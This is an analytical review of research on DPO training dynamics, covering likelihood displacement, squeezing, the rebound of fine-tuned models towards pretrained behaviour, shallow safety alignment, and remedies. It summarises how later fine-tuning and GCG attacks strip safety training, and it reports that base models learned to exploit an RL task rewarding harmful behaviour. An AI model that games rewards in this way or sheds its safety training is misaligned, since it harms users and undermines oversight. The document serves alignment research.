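A higher score predicts more displacement. Its formula is the one for the change in the chosen answer, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. If H⁺ = (1, 2), the score is 3 for H⁻ = (2, 3) and −6 for H⁻ = (3, −2). This agrees with the two-weight example, where the chosen answer became less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

To test the score, they took five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest group. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict whether the chosen answers would become less likely.

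The score also partly measures length. Almost all hidden states in these models have positive dot products with each other, so a long rejected answer gets a high score even if its content is quite different from that of the preferred answer. Comparing the score with a ranking by length alone would show how much the hidden states add.

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that replaces the sums with averages. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the problem returned when they kept more.

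This is promising, but 5% of the data is fewer than 20 pairs. With the reported batch size of 32, that may be a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Training on a random 5% would help separate the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the benefit of training less.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, emphasise a different property of the rejected answer, namely how unlikely it already is. If training only pushes one token down, the softmax function redistributes that token's probability unevenly. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the rejected token's score by 1 − π(y⁻), where π(y⁻) is its current probability, and raises every other token's score by that token's own current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and many others become less likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

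Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70, "Canberra" 0.20, "Melbourne" 0.09 and "Perth" 0.01, and "Perth" is the rejected answer. The table shows what happens when we only push "Perth" down, and when we also push "Canberra" up equally hard.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| "Perth" down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
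| "Perth" down, "Canberra" up | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

Rejecting an error the model rarely makes can thus strengthen the error it usually makes. But DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and in this example that more than compensates. Razin and colleagues proved that with one-word answers and a fixed hidden state, the chosen answer can never become less likely. They conclude that squeezing can't fully explain displacement, which also depends on how the hidden states change. In longer answers, the two pushes act in different contexts and may no longer balance. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this complicates the effect in practice.

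Their experiments do show probability moving towards what the model already favoured. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. At each position in the chosen answer, they also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such a concentrated distribution may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after too much DPO. The OLMo-3 recipe makes only one pass, so the effect there is probably smaller.

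Two papers from 2025 extend this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* studies models that handle both images and text. It attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to tell from the preferred ones, because training keeps lowering their probability after there is little left to learn from them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* applies a similar analysis to GRPO and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

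In all three explanations, the chosen answer becomes less likely because of the push against the rejected answer, and this can happen even when every label is correct. The explanations differ on which rejected answers are most dangerous. Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is very unlikely, whereas under gradient entanglement and the CHES score the danger is a rejected answer too similar to the chosen one. A developer who avoids very unlikely rejected answers can therefore easily end up with ones that are too similar, and vice versa.

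### Answers that differ by one name or date

Pairs for factual training often differ in only a few words. Suppose the chosen answer is "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927 and has met there ever since", and the rejected one gives the year as 1950. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs like this in a simplified model and found that one DPO step makes the correct year more likely but tends to make the words after it less likely. The probabilities of the words before the year don't change, because the two answers have identical gradients there.

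This happens because both answers continue in the same way after the year. Suppose the model gives "since" a probability of 0.9 after the correct year and 0.8 after the wrong one. Training on the chosen answer raises the score of "since" in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and training on the rejected answer lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The contexts are almost the same, so both changes affect much the same prediction, and the score falls overall. A longer shared ending adds more of these losses, which can outweigh the gain at the year.

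This argument depends on the model being more confident about the ending after the correct answer than after the wrong one. That may not be true for a popular myth, where the wrong answer leads into the more familiar text.

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost identical.

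The experiment supports the general pattern more than it supports the formula. According to the measured gradients, the chosen answers with shared endings should still have become more likely, but they did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

A fall in the probability of the whole sentence may also be less serious than it seems. If the model still gives the correct year but ends the sentence differently, it has lost no factual accuracy. The useful measurement is the probability of the year itself. If that falls, the harm is probably real, because only one year is correct and the lost probability must go to a wrong year or to an answer without a year. Razin and colleagues make the same point about maths, where earlier studies found that DPO tended to lower scores.

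F-DPO's pairs with planted errors are also nearly identical, but the trained models became more accurate overall. Displacement therefore doesn't make such pairs useless, at least when they are mixed with other pairs.

### Remedies and their costs

The table compares several remedies in the refusal experiment by the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability. "Human-labelled pairs" are refusals paired with compliant answers, all written by various other models.

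| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on pairs with low CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |

**More distinct pairs** address the cause of the problem, but filtering for them discards most of the data, and human-labelled pairs are expensive. Taking the chosen answer from another source is also risky in factual training, as Lin and colleagues showed with biographies. Pairing the most and least accurate of the model's own answers, as Mask-DPO does, should reduce that risk.

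**An added likelihood term** rewards the model directly for making the chosen answer more likely:

L = −log σ(m) − λ log π(y⁺|x)

Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen answers consistently became more likely under four methods with a term of this kind. One of these methods, DPOP, applies the term only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model.

The extra term can also make the rejected answer more likely, because it gives g⁺ more weight in the update. In the earlier example with g⁺ = (1, 2) and g⁻ = (2, 3), doubling that weight changes the chosen answer by 2 × 5 − 8 = +2 and the rejected one by 2 × 8 − 13 = +3, in units of C. Both become more likely, and the rejected answer gains more. Only a weight between 1.6 and 1.625 would make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The term also trains the model to imitate the whole chosen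 answer, including any facts the model hasn't learned.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible designs but don't report tests of either. The first divides each answer's gradient by its length, which guarantees that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if the step is small enough. But when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, they almost cancel, so the model learns little from the pair. This design also requires computing a separate gradient for each answer. The second learns which tokens matter and leaves the rest out of the loss. Mask-DPO leaves out whole sentences, so selecting individual tokens seems better suited to pairs that differ only in one date.

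**Fresh samples** from the current model should reduce squeezing, according to Ren and Sutherland, because training is then less likely to push down responses the model would never write. But the refusal pairs also came from the model, and DPO on them still caused severe displacement. As a model improves, its samples may become more alike, which would make the similarity problem worse. New rounds of sampling would at least reveal when displacement had led the model to comply instead of refusing.

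Ren and Sutherland tested a less obvious remedy, **SFT on both answers** before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely at first, so DPO causes less squeezing when it pushes them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen answers, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. For factual training, this would mean teaching the model false claims and relying on DPO to remove them, which seems a bad idea unless the developer checks each correction.

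A newer approach changes the optimiser instead of the data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the parameters don't raise the loss much. The paper's theory shows that this reduces squeezing, but it doesn't address pairs whose two answers are almost the same.

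### When displacement is harmless

Many requests have countless good answers, so it doesn't matter if one wording becomes less likely. For example, a chosen recipe for crab bisque can lose probability to a better recipe. The chosen answer may also be the less bad of two poor ones, in which case a developer would want both to become less likely. DPO often follows SFT on the chosen answers, which raises their probability, so a later fall may partly undo that rise. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT beforehand made the fall larger.

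In the refusal experiment, training on pairs with low CHES scores made the chosen refusals much less likely, yet the models refused more often, presumably because they had moved to other ways of refusing. Ordinary DPO also made the chosen refusals less likely, but those models refused less often.

The log-probability of the chosen answer is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor measure of success. To check whether training has corrected a model's answer about Australia's capital, a developer could sample many answers before and after and count how many name Canberra, however they phrase it.

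## Return to pretrained behaviour after further training

Training after DPO may undo its effects. Developers sometimes add further stages, as they did with OLMo-3, whose scores on short factual questions rose after DPO and fell again after later stages. Companies also fine-tune finished models on their own tasks. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, and they attribute this to the volume of pretraining data.

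### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a model with a lower loss on a dataset can store it in fewer bits. They therefore treat a model as a compressor of limited size that has to serve several datasets at once. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the compressor saves the most bits by fitting the pretraining text. They conclude that when a small third dataset disturbs the balance, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a slack one joined end to end, where nearly all the stretching happens in the slack spring, which represents the alignment data.

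This property, called elasticity, has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that distribution, and to return faster the further fine-tuning has moved it away.

The theorem behind the argument assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so their order makes no difference. Real models see the pretraining data first and the new data last. The signs in the proof also seem to be wrong. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the probabilities that the pretraining, alignment and new data give to the same piece of text, each scaled to average 1 and independent of the others. If there is k times as much pretraining data as alignment data, and l times as much new data, the compressor uses the mixture (kX₁ + X₂ + lX₃)/(k + 1 + l). As l starts to grow from zero, the average log-probability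 of dataset j changes at the rate

E[Xⱼ/(kX₁ + X₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

Multiplying the rate for the pretraining data by k and adding the rate for the alignment data gives 1 − 1 = 0. The two rates have opposite signs, so the fits to the two datasets can't both get worse. For large k, the fit to the alignment data improves, because the new text dilutes the pretraining text that had outweighed it. The published proof gives both rates the same sign, apparently because an approximation drops a term as large as the answer. The corrected calculation still contains the factor of k but no longer predicts a loss of alignment, so the evidence for elasticity comes from the experiments.

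### Forward and inverse alignment

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B and saved each model after each third of the data. They did this separately with Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA and BeaverTails (safe and unsafe answers). Each saved version then answered new prompts. They trained earlier versions on later versions' answers ("forward alignment") and later versions on earlier versions' answers ("inverse alignment").

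Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins ranging from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to nearly a third (0.2268 against 0.3229). Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean an easier return. A text's randomness limits how well any model can predict it, so if the later versions wrote more varied answers, training on those answers would have a higher loss in either direction. All three versions had also been through some SFT, so none of the comparisons involved the pretrained model itself.

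The rebound experiments come closer to testing whether models return to pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable IMDb film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in the other. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but after the same negative training their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The fall then slowed and levelled off. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (comparing Qwen at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

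All of these experiments used SFT in both directions. A further test on film reviews used DPO, but only for the reverse step. After SFT on positive reviews, the models were trained with DPO to prefer negative reviews over positive ones. They rebounded here too. This shows that DPO can undo SFT, but the study did not test whether a preference trained with DPO can be undone.

### Data volume or small changes

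The most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining data matters comes from TinyLlama, which Ji and colleagues tested after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. But a model with more pretraining may learn anything new faster, including how to write negative film reviews. Training the versions on something equally foreign to their pretraining data would help to separate general learning speed from a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. In another test, models that first learned to write negative reviews also rebounded when trained on positive ones, so the effect isn't limited to bad behaviour.

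A simpler explanation is that alignment changes the weights so little that a short run of further training can reverse the change. DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights and left its toxic neurons in place, so a small opposite change could plausibly restore the old behaviour even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

But small changes don't explain why the better-trained models ended up lower. Suppose a model had only one adjustable number, which set how positive its reviews were. A model that started at 90% positive would have to pass through 80% on its way down, and from there it would follow the same path as a model that started at 80%, so it could never fall below that model. If the difference in the final scores is real, longer training must have changed something that the score doesn't measure.

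### Driving and rebound forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest what that might be. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, and work out how one step of SFT changes this score. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training can move each token's score independently. The change is then proportional to

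a(1 − a) [(q⁺ − q⁻) · p − a Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − a) Σ(q⁻)²]

where a is the alignment score, p is the distribution of answers in the new training data, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the model's own distributions within the acceptable and the unacceptable answers. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on whether the new data look more like the model's acceptable answers or its unacceptable ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. They depend on how narrow the model's answers are, because a sum of squares is 1 for a single fixed answer and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

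If a model refuses harmful requests 80% of the time, always in the same words, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over ten harmful answers, the rebound force is −0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.78. If it instead has ten equally likely ways to refuse, the force is only −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.06.

The rebound force in this formula comes from the part of the SFT gradient that lowers the probability of the model's current outputs, not from pretraining. It would be the same if the model had refused 80% of requests from the start. When the two kinds of answer are equally narrow, the force pushes the score towards 50%, wherever the score was before alignment. It acts only during training, and it cancels the driving force exactly if the new data match what the model already produces. The theory therefore better explains why alignment is easy to disturb than why a model would return to a particular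 earlier state.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory with SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using up to 8,192 examples per stage and three random seeds. After safety training, training on unsafe answers quickly returned the safety rate to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Conversely, models that had learned to give harmful advice stopped giving it after a few steps of training on good advice.

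To vary narrowness, they trained models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, refusals that another model had written for each request, or those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Among models with the same safety rate, those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used only ordinary Alpaca instructions. The result fits the theory, but narrowness wasn't the only difference, because a fixed sentence is also shorter and doesn't mention the request.

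### Retraining the original behaviour

A model whose behaviour has returned to normal may still be affected by the earlier training. Huang and colleagues took models that had gone through both stages, at the point where their scores matched those from before the first stage, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment. They then trained the models on the original data again. Models with more first-stage training relearned the behaviour faster for safety, sentiment and harmful advice. A model that has unlearned harmful advice may therefore be easier to corrupt again than one would expect from its answers.

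Huang and colleagues also measured how probable the first-stage text still was. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the safe answers were 25% more probable per token than in the starting model if the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and 40% more if it had lasted 1,024. They consider this compatible with elasticity, but point out that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why the remaining difference depends on the length of the first stage.

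Part of that difference may simply come from additional training on film reviews. For positive film reviews, the corresponding figures were 11% and 13%, so most of the gain was already present after the shortest first stage. The second stage also consisted of film reviews, and training on reviews of any kind would make positive ones more probable. If models with a longer first stage also needed a longer second stage to return to the starting score, they received more of this training.

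Huang and colleagues leave DPO to future work. The formula should still be relevant to a DPO-trained model that later goes through SFT, because the rebound force depends on the model's current answers and not on how it learned them. If DPO has concentrated the probability on a few phrasings, as it did in the experiments on the squeezing effect, later SFT might undo the effects of DPO more easily.

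### Changes in the first few words

Alignment may also be fragile because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, leaving later training few predictions to reverse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for this pattern. The KL divergence between aligned and base models was largely concentrated in those first tokens. Just making an unaligned model more likely to open with a refusal made it about as safe as an aligned one in ordinary tests.

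The preference data may encourage this. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models and DPO models on answers cut off at various points, and concluded that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often appears early.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a proof that the gradients of both SFT and DPO fade at later positions. It has four steps:

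1. After the first few tokens of an answer, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Once a refusal has begun, for example, the model already knows how to finish it.
2. When one token has nearly all the probability, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the weights. Their sensitivity is below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the token scores depend on the weights.
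3. The DPO gradient is a sum over the tokens of both answers, and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the late tokens in each answer contribute little.
4. If the steps are small and few enough, the late predictions stay close to the base model's, and the same argument applies to the next step.

The first assumption is much too strong for real text. Lyu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to measure the probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is high for open-ended language, where many words would fit, and say the result supports a softer version of the assumption.

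That softer version has much weaker consequences. In SFT, if the correct token has probability p, the gradient with respect to the token scores at that position has a length between 1 − p and about 1.4(1 − p). This length is close to zero at p = 0.99, but it is at least 0.5 at p = 0.5, compared with at least 0.95 for a surprising first token at p = 0.05. The measurements therefore support a gradient that shrinks by about half rather than vanishing. A hundred later tokens could easily outweigh five early ones if their gradients point in similar directions.

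Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a similar result for a different reason. A token affects the gradient only if the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the finished answer, given the text so far. If every likely continuation of "I can't help with that" is harmless, the rest of the answer receives no training signal, however unpredictable its wording is. This applies to training that averages over the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does. The DPO loss includes every token of two fixed answers, so its gradient doesn't disappear just because earlier tokens have determined whether an answer is harmful.

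Both arguments probably apply less to facts than to refusals. The opening of a biography doesn't determine whether the dates in its last paragraph are right, and when a model's prediction of a date is uncertain, the correct date won't have a probability near 1. Factual training should therefore produce a signal throughout the answer, but none of these studies tested this.

### Repairs during alignment

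The narrowness experiments suggest that training on varied answers instead of a stock refusal is an easy precaution. Others try to extend alignment to later parts of the answer. Young proposes penalising the model for not returning to a safe answer after a harmful start. At the optimum, the penalty adds μγᵗ⁻¹ to the log-odds of returning at token t, where μ sets the penalty's strength and γ sets how quickly it fades. If the base model would return 1% of the time, μ = 5 raises this to 60% when γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, the chance at the fiftieth token is only about 1.5%. Protection late in the answer therefore requires γ close to 1, which also moves the model further from its base version.

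Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal from partly harmful drafts, using the drafts it was most likely to continue harmfully. On new drafts of the same kind, 3 to 6% of the completions were harmful, compared with 77 to 86% after ordinary safety training. On drafts of a different kind, the figures were 7 to 21% and 75 to 84%. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for harmful prompts, fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. These improvements are large, but the tests measure resistance to hostile inputs, so a model could pass all of them and still revert to its pretrained behaviour after fine-tuning.

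### Repairs during later training

Developers can also protect alignment while training the model on something new. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select training examples by the size of the gradient each one produces. Gradients are large where the aligned model's answer differs most from the target. The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, which differ from an assistant's wordy style.

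In a first test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 3,000 examples selected in different ways from 15,000 harmless ones. The original model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples near the median.

They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the TruthfulQA score, both averaged over the four stages. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA keeps the update for each task at right angles to the updates for earlier tasks.

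| Later training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% / 38.2 | 44.2% / 37.8 | 16.6% / 39.7 |
| Random fifth | 31.1% / 38.4 | 31.9% / 38.6 | 11.8% / 40.1 |
| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% / 37.8 | 43.6% / 38.6 | 17.8% / 39.7 |
| EWC | 17.4% / 38.1 | 40.2% / 38.0 | 14.1% / 40.5 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% / 42.9 | 23.3% / 40.0 | 6.8% / 42.3 |
| Fifth with medium gradients | 10.2% / 42.5 | 18.3% / 41.5 | 6.0% / 42.8 |
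| Fifth with the smallest gradients | 8.4% / 50.2 | 13.3% / 45.5 | 3.0% / 48.6 |

Training on examples with medium gradients worked better than training on a random subset, so the benefit doesn't come only from training less. It also preserved more truthfulness than ordinary fine-tuning did. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved the most alignment and truthfulness, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Clipping large gradients helped much less, lowering the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%. The KL penalty hardly helped, perhaps because it constrained the model on the new tasks and not on the harmful requests where alignment was being lost.

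The protection is far from complete. With medium-gradient examples, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 18.3% of harmful requests on average, and the rate varied widely between stages. Selecting the examples also adds 51% to the computation.

Bach and colleagues see their results as support for elasticity. Training on large-gradient examples left Llama-3.1-8B closer to its pretrained version than training on medium-gradient ones (a KL divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68) and further from its aligned version (0.14 versus 0.06). But if the large-gradient examples taught the model to give short, blunt answers, it might resemble the pretrained model in style without any general tendency to return to it. The evidence from the gradients is weak. Among the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in the relevant part of the last layer, large gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained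 model than medium ones did (cosines of 0.104 and 0.102 in Llama, 0.119 and 0.104 in Qwen). There was no difference in the middle layers.

Later training doesn't always undo alignment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared base and safety-trained models of about 7 billion parameters in a reinforcement learning task that rewarded harmful behaviour. The base models learned to exploit the task, while the safety-trained models did so little or not at all. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can reward only what the model writes. If a model behaves harmfully once in 10,000 answers, there is only about a 10% chance that 1,000 samples will contain an example to reinforce. SFT doesn't have this limit because its training text comes from outside the model. In some reinforcement learning environments, however, safety training made the outcome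 worse.
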